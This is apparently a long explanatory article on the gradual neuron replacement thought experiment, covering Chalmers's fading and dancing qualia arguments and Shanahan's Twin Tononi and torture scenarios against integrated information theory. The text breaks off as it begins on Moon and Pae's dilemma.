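# Gradual neuron replacement and fading qualia as an argument against integrated information theory

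## The thought experiment and the theory it is aimed at

Gradual neuron replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with an electronic device that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron would have, then does the same with the other neurons, one by one, until none are left. Each device sends the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so the rest of the brain carries on as before, and so do the person's speech and movements. At the end, the person still laughs at the same jokes and still complains of headaches. The question is what has happened to the person's experience, including whether they still feel the headaches.

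According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system act on one another, and those of an ordinary digital computer do so in the wrong way. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". If they are right, a person whose brain was gradually replaced by such a machine would lose nearly all experience and never mention it. Critics take that as a reason to doubt the theory.

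### The scenario and its history

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) describes how the surgery would work in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Each silicon chip has tiny transducers that convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal, and convert the chip's output back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a digital link can replace the transducers between them. The silicon region grows, with biochemistry remaining only at its edge, until the whole brain is silicon. If other cells, such as glial cells, turn out to matter, chips replace those as well.

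Chalmers lists earlier versions of the story by Zenon Pylyshyn in 1980, Steven Savitt in 1982, Tom Cuda in 1985 and John Searle in 1992. The story seems to have grown out of a dispute over Searle's work. Pylyshyn's piece appeared in the same volume of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* as "Minds, Brains, and Programs", where Searle argued that running a program cannot by itself give a machine a mind. Savitt named Searle in his title, and Cuda called his paper "Against Neural Chauvinism".

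The roboticist Hans Moravec also told the story in a book. According to Özkural's *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2018), Moravec suggested that conscious experience would not change at all. In Searle's version, the patient is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly telling the doctors that he sees a red object. Özkural presents this gradual loss of consciousness as Searle's settled opinion. In the passage that Chalmers quotes, though, Searle offers it as something we can imagine, and he also raises the possibility that the patient would end up paralysed.

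Chalmers's contribution was to turn the story into a reductio. If experience did fade during the surgery, the patient would be a rational person who is wrong about nearly everything they feel, and Chalmers finds this too implausible to accept.

### What the surgery leaves unchanged

*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. A *report* is anything a subject says or does that expresses a judgment about its own experience, such as saying "that's a very bright red" or pressing a button marked "seen". Tononi and Koch note that in the laboratory the ability to report has become the gold standard for deciding whether someone is conscious. This standard can't be used to tell whether gradual replacement changes a subject's experience, because the thought experiment stipulates that every report stays the same before, during and after the surgery.

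Reports stay the same because the surgery preserves what Chalmers calls *functional organization*, the abstract pattern of causal interaction among a system's components, usually together with its inputs and outputs. To specify a functional organization one has to give

1. a number of components,
2. for each component, a number of possible states, and
3. the dependencies, meaning how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the component states.

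The description includes nothing else, so the components could be neurons, chips or, in an example that Chalmers takes from the philosopher Ned Block, the people of China passing messages to one another.

A brain has many functional organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. If each hemisphere counts as a single component, the organization has only two parts and is almost no help in predicting what the person will say. Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to fix all of the system's behaviour and dispositions to behave, and he thinks the level of single neurons is probably sufficient. Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they share their organization at such a grain and their components are in corresponding states at the time. Without the condition on states, a sleeping twin might count as an isomorph of a waking one, even though the twins do not have the same experiences.

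Functionalism about consciousness is, broadly, the view that consciousness depends on organization of this kind. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue against a more specific version, computational functionalism, which they define in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* as the thesis that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Chalmers defends a principle he calls *organizational invariance*, according to which any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same experiences as the original.

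Chalmers's principle concerns what can happen under the actual laws of nature. He grants that a perfect silicon copy with no experience is logically possible. Most people can conceive of one, and the idea seems to contain no contradiction. But a coherent description of an unconscious copy doesn't show that anyone could build one, just as describing a universe without relativity doesn't refute Einstein.

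Defenders of IIT cannot appeal only to logical possibility, because their claim about computers concerns ordinary machines that obey the actual laws of nature. Their dispute with Chalmers is therefore about what would really happen to the patient.

### Integrated information theory

IIT starts from experience and works toward the brain, whereas most theories of consciousness do the reverse. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with the fact that experience exists, then list five properties that they take every conceivable experience to have. An experience exists for the subject who has it (intrinsicality). It is this particular experience (information). It is a single whole that cannot be divided into separate experiences (integration). It has definite borders and contains no more and no less than what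 is within them (exclusion). It also has structure (composition). For example, someone who wakes up in a bedroom sees a wall, a bed and a body, with the body on the bed and the bed in the room.

Albantakis and colleagues regard all five as irrefutable. But in *Integrated information theory*, a sympathetic but independent review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) call exclusion a reasonable assumption that is not obvious from introspection.

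The theory then gives each property a physical counterpart. It holds that to exist physically is to have cause–effect power, which means being able to change other things and be changed by them. A substrate of consciousness is a set of units that an experimenter could in principle observe and manipulate. It must have cause–effect power over itself, and this power must be specific, unified, definite and structured.

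To check whether a system meets these conditions, one starts with a table called its *transition probability matrix*. Each row is a state an experimenter could put the system in, each column is a state the system could be in one step later, and each cell gives the probability of going from the first to the second. Two units that can each be on or off have four joint states, so their table has four rows and four columns. The table includes states the system may never enter by itself, and the calculation weights all states equally. IIT's result therefore depends on what the units *would* do in other circumstances as well as on what they are doing now.

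Albantakis and colleagues work through a network of three such units, A, B and C, at a moment when A is off and the other two are on. One candidate for consciousness is the pair A and B. When they evaluate this pair, they treat C as background, and its effects on A or B are not credited to the pair. They then use the pair's current state and its table to find the next state that the pair most strongly brings about and the previous state that most strongly accounts for the current one.

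Then comes the *partition*. One cuts the connections between A and B, in one direction or in both, by feeding the receiving unit random noise in place of the signal, and looks at how much less probable the selected state has become. On the effect side the measure is

φ = p × log₂(p / p′)

where p is the probability with which the intact pair produces its selected next state, and p′ is the probability after the cut. If the cut brings the probability down from 1 to ½, φ is 1. If the cut makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and φ is 0. A similar formula covers the cause side, and the lower of the two figures counts. A larger system has many possible cuts, and there one uses the cut that does the least damage relative to the most that a cut in that place could do. The outcome is the *system integrated information*, φs or "small phi". It measures how far the causal power of the whole over itself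 goes beyond that of its parts taken separately. For A and B in this example it comes to 0.17.

IIT's *exclusion postulate* determines which units belong to the conscious system. Among overlapping candidates, only the one with the highest φs counts. A alone has a φs of 0.04, and A, B and C together have 0.13, but the pair A and B has the highest value. In IIT, a set of units with a higher φs than every set overlapping it is a *complex*, the physical substrate of an experience. C is outside the complex even though it interacts with A and B, and the three units together have no experience despite their φs of 0.13. The same comparison determines the grain of the description, that is, whether the units are molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and whether one step lasts a millisecond or a second.

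IIT then analyzes the parts of a complex. If the pair is a complex, A alone, B alone, and A and B jointly each specify a cause and an effect within it. Albantakis and colleagues call these *distinctions*. Where two distinctions concern the same unit in the same state, a *relation* binds them. The distinctions and relations of a complex make up its *cause–effect structure*. IIT identifies the experience with this structure, and what the experience is like with the structure's form. The sum of the φ values of all the distinctions and relations is Φ ("big phi"), which IIT takes to be the amount of experience.

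So φs identifies the complex, and Φ measures the experience that goes with it. Accounts of older versions of the theory use one symbol. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), for example, uses Φ-max for the integrated information of a complex. People still use "Φ" loosely for both.

### Why a computer gets a near-zero verdict

Both numbers depend heavily on wiring. Albantakis and colleagues compare several networks of six units, all in the same state. A densely cross-connected lattice, in which each unit has its own pattern of connections, forms a single complex with a Φ of 11,452. Six units in a ring, each copying the one before, also form a single complex, but its Φ is only 7.65. A network in which all signals must pass through one central unit breaks up into one pair and four isolated units. Albantakis and colleagues think the back of the cerebral cortex resembles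 the lattice.

A conventional computer, in their view, is more like the network that breaks up. Its processor fetches numbers from memory through a narrow channel and works on a few at a time. When one simulated neuron excites another, the processor reads some numbers and writes another; no physical counterpart of the first neuron acts on a counterpart of the second. Wherever the connections in a circuit run strictly one way, φs is exactly zero, because cutting the circuit in the opposite direction removes no connections and so changes nothing. Any loops are local, and exclusion favours these small clusters over the machine as a whole. Loading a different program changes which transistors are on and off, but not the wiring. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the whole computer would therefore probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure,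 whatever software it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* states that this includes a flawless simulation of a human brain.

Nobody has calculated φs or Φ for an actual computer. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has computed Φ for *any* real physical system, and they argue that it is not even well defined for one. Albantakis and colleagues themselves say that a full analysis is feasible only for idealized systems of a few units. The zero for strictly one-way circuits follows from the definitions, but a working processor has feedback in its registers and its clock. The verdict on real machines is therefore extrapolated from very small models, including the basic stored-program computer that Findlay and colleagues analyse. The reasoning is also not obvious to outsiders. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Chalmers publicly asked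 for an explanation of why von Neumann machines, which keep program and data in a common memory, could not be conscious on IIT.

*What we are is more than what we do* allows that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are, provided its causal structure was very similar to that of a natural brain. Under IIT, the problem with a conventional computer is its layout, so the replacement thought experiment threatens the theory most directly when the patient ends up as a program on conventional hardware.

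Suppose such a computer simulates the brain of a person with a headache, neuron by neuron, in the same state and with a similar body attached, and that the simulation shares the brain's functional organization. Chalmers's principle implies that the machine has every experience the person has, including the headache, whereas IIT implies that it has almost no experience, and that the little there is belongs to scattered bits of circuitry. The person and the machine will both say "my head hurts" at the same moment and in the same tone. Gradual replacement connects the two by a long series of small steps. If IIT is right, the patient's headache stops somewhere along that series, but the patient keeps reporting it.

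## The case that experience survives replacement

Philosophers who deny that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious often appeal to intuition. For example, they find it hard to believe that the people of China could together have a headache by passing messages to one another, as in Block's thought experiment. Searle makes the same point with a set of water pipes. Chalmers answers that it is just as hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons could produce a headache, but they do. He thinks the debate has reached a stand-off because both sides have intuitions and neither can easily collect evidence about experience, and he uses gradual replacement to try to break it.

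David Chalmers uses the *fading qualia* thought experiment to argue that a functional isomorph of a conscious person would have some experience, and the *dancing qualia* thought experiment to argue that it would have the same experience as the person. He presented both in his 1995 paper and expanded them in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), with more objections and replies.

### The fading qualia argument

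Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for a philosophy course, puts the argument in two premises. If a functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience altogether, then fading qualia are possible. Fading qualia are not possible. So no functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience altogether. ("Possible" here means compatible with the actual laws of nature.)

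This is accurate but leaves a lot out. The first of the two premises holds only if experience could not vanish all at once, and Chalmers has to argue for that separately. A fuller version begins with the claim he wants to refute, which is that some functional isomorph of a conscious person, with silicon chips for neurons, has no experience. He calls this isomorph Robot. The argument then goes:

1. A series of systems leads from the person to Robot. Each differs from the one before by a single neuron, and all of them are functional isomorphs of the person.
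2. The person has rich experience and Robot has none, so along the series experience either vanishes suddenly or fades gradually.
3. It does not vanish suddenly.
4. If it fades, then some system partway along, called Joe, is still conscious but has much poorer experience than the person.
5. Joe makes the same judgments about his experience as the person does, and he is just as rational.
6. A rational conscious being is not wrong about nearly everything it experiences.

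If Robot has no experience, premises 1 to 5 imply that Joe is rational, conscious and wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Premise 6 is that there is no such being. Chalmers concludes that Robot has experience.

Premise 1 requires only that the surgery be possible in principle. As Chalmers says in the book, the chip could simulate the neuron or look up the right response in a table, so long as it gives the same output for the same input. Someone might object that a chip would not fit into the space of a neuron along with its transducers and a store of chemicals. He replies that the store can be tiny, because the systems need to be isomorphic for only a few seconds, and that we could always imagine a bigger brain. Others might suspect that no chip could do what a neuron does, perhaps because no computation can reproduce it. In that case there are no silicon isomorphs, and organizational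 invariance implies nothing about silicon, since it only concerns what isomorphs would experience if there were any.

### Why experience would not vanish all at once

Chalmers imagines the person at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans, with the smell of junk food in the air and a throbbing headache. The players wear bright red and yellow. Robot behaves the same way at the same game but, by hypothesis, experiences none of it.

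Suppose experience vanishes suddenly at some point during the replacement. Then one system experiences the whole game in full colour, and the next, with one more chip, experiences nothing. Chalmers finds this bizarre. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, since there is no reason why experience should stop at 50 percent silicon rather than 25. We could also replace the crucial neuron in smaller pieces. Then either a few molecules determine whether the person experiences anything, or experience fades as the surgeon replaces that neuron, which is the fading case again.

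Chalmers's main reason for rejecting a sudden disappearance of experience is that it would need a jump in the laws of nature. In every fundamental law we know, a quantity that depends on a continuous quantity varies continuously with it. Even in nonlinear systems, where a tiny change can have an enormous effect, he says the dependence is still continuous, so some in-between change would produce an in-between effect, which in this case means faded experience. The sensitivity of these systems usually comes from many gradual dependencies combined, and these can't add up to a jump.

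The premise that experience would not suddenly disappear extends a pattern from physics to the laws that connect brains with experience, and nobody has yet established any of those laws. The pattern makes sudden disappearance look unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and Chalmers claims no more than that.

The 1995 paper also gives a weaker argument. If replacing a single neuron could end a person's whole experience, we could switch that experience off and on by swapping the neuron with its chip and back again. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that this is not so absurd. Some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience consists of separate frames with gaps in between. If it does, we would not expect anyone to notice the gaps, because nobody is there to notice anything during a gap.

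### Joe

If experience does not vanish suddenly during the replacement, it fades. Joe, who is halfway through, still has experiences, but where the original person sees bright red, he sees a tepid pink. Many shades that look different to the original person look the same to Joe. He hears the roar of a crowd as a distant rumble and feels a headache as the mildest twinge.

Chalmers allows that the details could differ, and Joe's colours might instead have darkened almost to black. But however the fading goes, experiences must stop being bright before they vanish, and fine distinctions must disappear before the end. Otherwise they would all vanish at once, which would be another sudden disappearance.

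Joe knows nothing about this. He exclaims over the bright uniforms, lists subtle differences between reds that he experiences as one colour, and may complain about the noise. He isn't lying. If judging is a matter of functioning in a certain way, Joe really does judge that the uniforms look bright to him. He can't find out that he is wrong, because finding out would change his functional organization, which the thought experiment holds fixed.

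Chalmers is willing to accept that Robot could be this misguided, since on the opponent's view Robot has no conscious subject to be wrong. He objects to the cases in the middle of the series, such as Joe, who is conscious. In every case we know of, conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. Joe is neither, so if he is possible, consciousness and cognition can diverge in a way that we have never observed. People with blindness denial, who insist that they can see, make similarly large errors, but Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired.

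Experience sometimes fades in ordinary life, for instance when we fall asleep. But our functioning changes too, and a drowsy person does not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog's experience of colour is poorer than ours, and dogs are also worse at telling colours apart. Joe, however, can tell apart every wavelength that the person can.

Chalmers argues in a note to the book that reinterpreting Joe's words would not remove his mistakes about distinctions. Perhaps Joe now uses "red experience" to mean the pinkish experience he actually has, in which case he is right to say he is having one. But if he says that two shades look different to him when they look the same, he is wrong whatever he means by "red".

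The same notes discuss Cuda's argument that the description of Joe is senseless, not just implausible. Cuda argues that if it made sense to describe someone as this badly mistaken, it would also make sense to think that we are, and that it clearly doesn't. Chalmers thinks the hypothesis does make sense, but that he knows it is false in his own case because he directly experiences bright red. Joe would say exactly the same thing about himself, though, so it is not obvious how much Chalmers's reply should reassure us.

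### Searle's patient

In Searle's version of the story, the patient is going blind while his voice calmly reports a red object. He knows that his experience is shrinking, and he is amazed to find that he is losing control of his behaviour. Searle then imagines the patient's experience shrinking to nothing while his behaviour remains the same. If that is what would happen, experience can fade in someone who, unlike Joe, has true beliefs about it, although those beliefs have no effect on anything he does.

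Chalmers replies that there is no room in the system for these beliefs. Unless we accept a very strong form of dualism, we should expect a new belief to change how a system functions, even if the change never affects behaviour. But the patient's functional organization is the same as it was before the surgery. His remaining neurons are a subset of those that supported his old beliefs, and they are doing what they did then. Losing some neurons might explain why he lost a belief, but not how he gained a new one. Searle is surely not suggesting that the new beliefs are in the silicon. The only remaining explanation is a magical interaction between neurons and silicon that makes no difference to any processing.

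Chalmers concedes that changing the brain's material might just conceivably turn a few experiences from red to blue. He finds it far less credible that this change could turn the thought "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" If it could, a person's beliefs would depend on the material in a completely arbitrary way.

The reply rests on the assumption that beliefs depend on how a system functions. Someone who rejects this assumption can still maintain that a patient like Searle's is possible, but they then need an account of belief that explains how a person can be amazed when nothing in their brain is working differently, which Searle does not give.

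Searle also considers a case in which the patient becomes paralysed. This case is consistent with organizational invariance, because the patient no longer has his original functional organization.

### Whether the argument is a sorites

A sorites argument reaches an absurd conclusion by small steps. For example, a million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap. The argument from gradual replacement can look like a sorites. The person is conscious, and replacing one neuron in a conscious system leaves it conscious, so Robot is conscious.

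Chalmers agrees that the argument would be a sorites if it assumed that replacing one neuron always leaves a conscious system conscious, but he never claims this. Sorites arguments depend on treating a continuum as if it were a sharp division, whereas he accepts from the start that there might be a continuum between rich experience and none. As Mogensen notes, he seems to allow that a single replacement could take a system from faint, badly degraded experience to none.

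Small steps matter only in Chalmers's case against sudden disappearance, where he objects to a large change from rich experience to none. His objection to Joe doesn't depend on the size of the steps, and it would be just as strong if someone described Joe without mentioning the rest of the series.

### How far the argument extends

If this reasoning works for silicon, it works for other materials too. Chalmers imagines replacing neurons one at a time with tiny people who pass signals to each other, or with people of normal size who have radio links to the body. These people then take over each other's tasks, keeping written records of the state of every component they are responsible for, until one person does all the work. Chalmers thinks the experience survives if the brain's causal organization does, even if only among marks on paper. The experience would not belong to the person doing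 the work, who only helps carry out the causal interactions.

This last system resembles a conventional computer, with the worker as its processor and the written records as its memory. Chalmers's condition that the causal organization survives therefore matters especially to defenders of IIT who deny that such computers have experience.

The argument might prove too much. Block described a giant look-up table that stores a response to every possible pattern of inputs. It would behave just like a person but plausibly would not be conscious. If we could build a series of systems leading from a person to the table, it seems Chalmers would have to say that the table is conscious.

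Chalmers gives two reasons why the argument does not extend to a look-up table. The table and the systems leading up to it work by quite different mechanisms from a brain, so they might not make the person's judgments, and without those judgments none of them is a case like Joe's. It is also unclear how a brain could be turned into a look-up table by small steps while its behaviour stayed the same. If some of the steps are large, it is no longer strange for experience to vanish at one of them. The argument therefore requires the systems to match internally as well as in behaviour.

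### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where the person sees red. Philosophers call this possibility *inverted qualia*, and the fading argument does not rule it out. The systems between the person and Robot could have intermediate colour experiences as intense and as finely divided as the person's. They would be right to say that their experiences are vivid and that two shades look different, so none of them would be in Joe's position.

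Chalmers has another argument for this case. Suppose he is looking at an apple and experiencing red, while his silicon isomorph experiences blue, and that ten steps separate them, each replacing 10 percent of the brain. Some differences in colour are too small to notice, but ten of these would add up to a slightly different red at most. At least one of the steps must therefore make a difference big enough for a single person to notice.

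Chalmers compares the two systems on either side of that step. For simplicity, he supposes that he is one of them and experiences red, while the other, Bill, experiences blue. They differ physically only in one region, where Chalmers has neurons and Bill has chips.

The surgeon now builds a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and installs it in Chalmers's head as a backup. The backup receives the same signals as his neural circuit, so its activity matches that circuit's, but it has no effect on the rest of the brain. A switch can disconnect the neural circuit and connect the backup in its place.

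Before anyone flips the switch, he experiences red, because the idle circuit plays no part in his processing. Afterward he is more or less the same system as Bill, so he experiences blue. If someone flips the switch back and forth, his experience of the apple will alternate between red and blue.

But he will not notice. The two circuits are functionally isomorphic, so he behaves exactly as he would have without the switch. He can't come to believe that his experience has changed, for the same reason that Searle's patient can't come to believe that he is going blind. Chalmers finds it entirely implausible that a rational person could look straight at the apple with full attention and miss the change.

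The switch works just as well against absent qualia. If we switch between two points on the way to Robot where experience is noticeably different, the person's experience alternates between vivid and tepid. In both of his writings from the 1990s, Chalmers considered this the stronger of his two arguments because the change is sudden and striking. According to Mogensen, Chalmers had changed his mind by 2010 and now prefers the fading argument.

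The molecules in our neurons constantly move and change while the neurons go on doing the same job. If experience depends on more than functional organization, our own experiences may be changing with them. We normally dismiss this sceptical worry because we think we would notice, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia, in which experience changes without the subject noticing, can't give that answer.

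Chalmers adds that performing the experiment would be pointless, since we already know he would report a constant red. He still thinks this report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But his opponents predict the same report, so it doesn't seem to be evidence for either side.

The argument has some gaps, as he admits:

- The switch can't replace too much at once. If it replaced half the brain, one could say that it created a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with.
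- Very slight inversions, such as dark red to a slightly darker red, could consist entirely of unnoticeable steps.
- A circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain can't simply take over from a neural one, and a switch can't change a person's history. So experience might still depend on speed or on the past.
- People often miss large changes in parts of an image that they are not attending to, so unattended experiences might dance.

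Chalmers thinks there is no good reason to hold any of the positions these gaps leave open. For example, it would be odd if functional organization determined only our experience of what we attend to.

The philosopher Terry Horgan suggested to Chalmers that dancing qualia might be less strange than they seem. If we rewired someone's brain so that blue inputs played the role of red ones, then rewired everything further along to compensate, their behaviour would stay the same but their experience would presumably switch from red to blue. Chalmers doubts that any simple rewiring could compensate for all the effects on memory and movement. Even if it could, the person's functional organization would change, though their behaviour would not. He imagines that such a person would notice the switch and feel as if a puppeteer were interfering with their actions. Unlike in Searle's case, the change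 in organization leaves room for these extra beliefs.

### What an opponent has to deny

Chalmers presents his argument as one from plausibility. He doubts that anything in this area can be proved, since we can't even disprove the hypothesis that only one being in the universe is conscious. He compares his scenarios to Schrödinger's cat, which gave every interpretation of quantum mechanics something awkward to explain without settling which was right. An opponent can always maintain that Robot has no experience by denying one of the premises, but must then accept consequences that Chalmers finds implausible.

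Chalmers sees only two tenable ways to resist the argument. One is to deny premise 3 and accept that experience vanishes suddenly, along with a discontinuity in the laws of nature. This may also help against the dancing qualia argument, because if the silicon circuit removes experience altogether, there is no conscious subject to miss the change while it is connected. The other is to accept that Joe is possible and deny premise 6, that a rational conscious being can't be wrong about nearly everything it experiences. This also requires accepting that a rational person could fail to notice the dancing apple.

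Searle's description of the patient can be right only if premise 5 is false, because the patient's judgments are no longer those of the person he was before the surgery. Block denies a different part of that premise. According to Mogensen, Block suggests that Joe is less rational than the original person because his introspective processes are misfiring. Mogensen himself prefers to challenge premise 2. He argues that experience may neither vanish suddenly nor fade, because for part of the series it may be indeterminate whether the patient is conscious.

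People who think the surgery is impossible even in principle can deny premise 1. If they deny it because they think silicon could never do what neurons do, their objection doesn't conflict with organizational invariance, which applies only to functional isomorphs. If they object only to the systems that are part neuron and part chip, Chalmers asks whether the principle holds for other pairs of systems that do allow gradual replacement. It would be arbitrary if it held only for those.

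Defenders of IIT cannot respond this way if they grant that a conventional computer could be a functional isomorph of a brain. They must reject the series in premise 1 for some other reason or deny one of the remaining five premises.

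## The argument turned against integrated information theory

Chalmers aimed his argument at anyone who thinks a silicon copy of a brain could lack experience. Defenders of IIT don't quite fit that description, since they allow that a silicon brain with the right causal structure would be conscious. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, changed the neuron-replacement thought experiment so that it applies to them too. He disputes Tononi and Koch's claim that a computer simulating a brain would not be conscious.

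### From chips in the head to a computer outside it

Shanahan begins with a procedure much like Chalmers's. An injection carries tens of billions of nanobots to the brain, where a team at each neuron measures how it signals, maps its connections and specifies a digital equivalent. The nanobots then rearrange themselves into that equivalent, switch the neuron off and take over its function.

Shanahan sees three possible outcomes. Consciousness might vanish suddenly once the number of replaced neurons passes some threshold, fade gradually and disappear with the last neuron, or persist throughout. Functionalists are committed to persistence. Shanahan assigns fading to Tononi and Koch because he expects Φ to fall as the share of simulated neurons grows and to be negligible at the end. Fading is a natural guess, since they describe consciousness as graded, but it doesn't follow directly from their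 argument, as Shanahan says it does. Their argument concerns a finished simulation and leaves open whether consciousness would be lost gradually during the replacement. Shanahan's main cases don't depend on whether the loss is gradual, because they compare the person before the procedure with the simulation after it.

The procedure still has a flaw as an argument against IIT. If each team of nanobots simply replaced its neuron, the new network would have the same physical connections as the old one, including every feedback loop. Φ might stay high, and a defender of IIT could agree that the patient is still conscious. Shanahan therefore needs to remove the physical feedback connections as well. In his version, the nanobots only relay signals between the neuron's neighbours and an external computer. They digitize the signals arriving at the neuron and send them to the computer, which calculates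 the neuron's response, and then pass this response to the neighbours.

Two neurons, A and B, might excite each other. Once the computer has taken over A, signals from B leave the head and A's responses come back. Once it has taken over B too, it also simulates the connections between them, and nothing travels between the places where A and B used to be. The processor now implements the loop by updating some numbers in turn. As the computer takes over more neurons, the nanobots have less and less to do. Shanahan credits Chalmers with a similar extension of the story in 2010.

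Moving to a computer also affects what counts as a unit, because Albantakis and colleagues require each unit of a conscious system to be internally an irreducible whole. They think that real neurons probably meet this condition and that simulated neurons in a program do not.

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, makes much the same change. His nanobots keep only the parts that act on the rest of the brain, and a radio link connects them to a feed-forward program on a conventional computer. He claims that under IIT this hybrid of neurons and nanobots would have a Φ of zero. That claim is too strong, because as long as some neurons remain, they still act on one another. Under IIT, the computer's Φ also depends on its physical wiring, so running a feed-forward program doesn't guarantee a Φ of zero.

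Cerullo also thinks that the subject would be aware of the fading but unable to report it. Searle's patient is in the same position, and Chalmers's objection to that case applies here too. Finally, Cerullo argues that IIT is especially vulnerable to dancing qualia because it takes the unity of experience as an axiom, and a switch could interrupt that unity at any moment. But the axiom is that each experience is a single whole. It doesn't imply that experience never stops, and Tononi accepts that it stops in dreamless sleep.

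### Twin Tononi

Shanahan now supposes that the patient is Tononi himself and that nobody tells him about the procedure. Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi. By hypothesis, Twin Tononi behaves exactly as Tononi would have, so he keeps defending IIT, rejecting functionalism and insisting that he is conscious.

Then someone scans his brain and shows him the result. His biological neurons are inactive, and a digital simulation produces everything he says and does. Shanahan gives him three options:

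1. He can doubt the scan.
2. He can give up his claim to be conscious.
3. He can give up his rejection of functionalism.

The scan is accurate, so it would reflect badly on Twin Tononi if no amount of evidence could convince him of that. He is also very unlikely to decide that he isn't conscious. Tononi and Koch call consciousness "the one fact I am absolutely certain of", and whatever makes Tononi say this has a functional counterpart in his twin. Shanahan concludes that Twin Tononi will come to accept functionalism. The original Tononi will then have to tell him that he is wrong about his own consciousness.

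A defender of IIT could reply that Twin Tononi doesn't have to become a functionalist. If he is sure that he is conscious and accepts that he is a simulation, he has to reject IIT's conclusion about computers. But he could still believe that consciousness depends on causal structure and look for a better way to measure it in a machine.

More seriously, Twin Tononi's change of mind isn't evidence that he is conscious, because he would do whatever Tononi would do after seeing the same scan, whether or not he had any experience. If Shanahan is right about Tononi's psychology, the biological Tononi, shown a convincing fake scan, would also conclude that a simulation can be conscious, and he would be relying on a false report about his own head. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has raised a similar difficulty for Chalmers, which he calls the "audience problem". As Downes summarizes it, the people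 the argument is meant to persuade have no reason to believe a silicon patient who claims to be conscious.

Twin Tononi is also less of a problem for IIT than Joe, the half-replaced patient in Chalmers's argument. If IIT is right, Twin Tononi has almost no experience to be wrong about, so he is more like Robot, whose errors Chalmers was willing to accept.

Shanahan imagines asking Tononi how he knows that he isn't the twin. Tononi would presumably answer that he is conscious and that, according to IIT, a simulation would not be. Before the scan, Twin Tononi would give the same answer. If we asked how they know that they are conscious, their answers would match again. Tononi can reply that he has the experience and his twin only says the words. This is correct if IIT is true, but the twin would say it too. Shanahan argues that this is because Φ plays no part in producing what either of them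 says. He admits that functionalists face a similar problem, since nobody can observe their own functional organization by introspection either.

### Torture and the $10,000 offer

To get past this stalemate, Shanahan makes the procedure reversible. A switch turns off the simulation and reactivates the dormant biological neurons, with their synapses adjusted to match any changes in their digital counterparts. In his scenario, someone turns Tononi into Twin Tononi without telling him, tortures Twin Tononi, and switches him back.

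If IIT is right, Twin Tononi feels almost nothing, though he screams, bleeds and begs for mercy. The restored Tononi remembers the torture and complains about it, then learns that his brain was a simulation at the time. Shanahan considers whether he would withdraw the complaint. Tononi could consistently reply that he now realizes he never felt any pain, but that the memories are horrible and nobody should have given them to him. Shanahan finds it implausible that anyone would deny their own memory of torture to save a view about functionalism, but he doesn't rule this answer out.

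This case challenges IIT more than the scan does, because the restored Tononi is a conscious and rational person who is badly wrong about his own experience. But he is wrong only about the past. The procedure writes new synaptic strengths into his brain, and anyone who thinks memories depend on synapses should accept that this could produce a vivid memory of something that never happened. A functionalist would agree that the memory was false if a technician had made up the synaptic strengths. In Shanahan's story, they come from a simulation of a man being tortured, and the dispute is about whether that simulation was in pain. Tononi's memory can't settle the dispute, because he would have the same memory either way.

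Shanahan then imagines Tononi being offered $10,000 to go through the procedure again, except that this time all memory of the torture is erased before he is switched back. According to IIT, he will feel no pain and remember none, so he should have no reason to refuse. But Shanahan suggests that nobody would accept, however committed to IIT or short of money.

Suppose he is right. Defenders of IIT might refuse because they don't believe what they write about computers, or they might believe it without being certain. Let c be Tononi's confidence that the simulation feels nothing, and let L be the smallest sum for which he would agree to real torture. If nothing else matters to him, he should refuse whenever

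(1 − c) × L > $10,000

If he is 99 percent confident, he should refuse unless he would undergo real torture for a million dollars or less. Most people would want more. One percent is also a small amount of doubt to have about a theory whose central quantity nobody has calculated for an actual computer.

He might have other reasons to refuse. The simulation controls his own body, so he would wake up with the wounds unless the torturers left no marks. People also dread things they believe are harmless. Functionalists could be in the same position. Those who are sure that experience persists should accept $10,000 to let a surgeon permanently replace their whole brain, but many would probably decline without giving up functionalism.

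Shanahan could respond by offering more money. Someone who accepts a million dollars is fairly confident that simulations feel nothing, while someone who refuses any sum probably isn't. The offer would then measure how strongly people believe IIT's conclusion, but give no evidence about whether it is true.

Shanahan doesn't claim to have shown that a digital brain would be conscious. He compares saying "I am conscious" to a magician stepping out of a box and shouting "Ta da!", which presents the magician to the audience but makes no claim that anyone could check. He would keep integrated information as a measure with clinical uses but drop the idea that it explains what consciousness is. He thinks we would have to live with human-level AI to work out whether we should treat it as conscious.

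### Moon and Pae's dilemma

Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, use fading and dancing qualia to pose a dilemma for IIT. In their example, a patient named Mary is looking at a ripe tomato and doesn't notice her experience of red disappearing as chips replace the neurons responsible for it.

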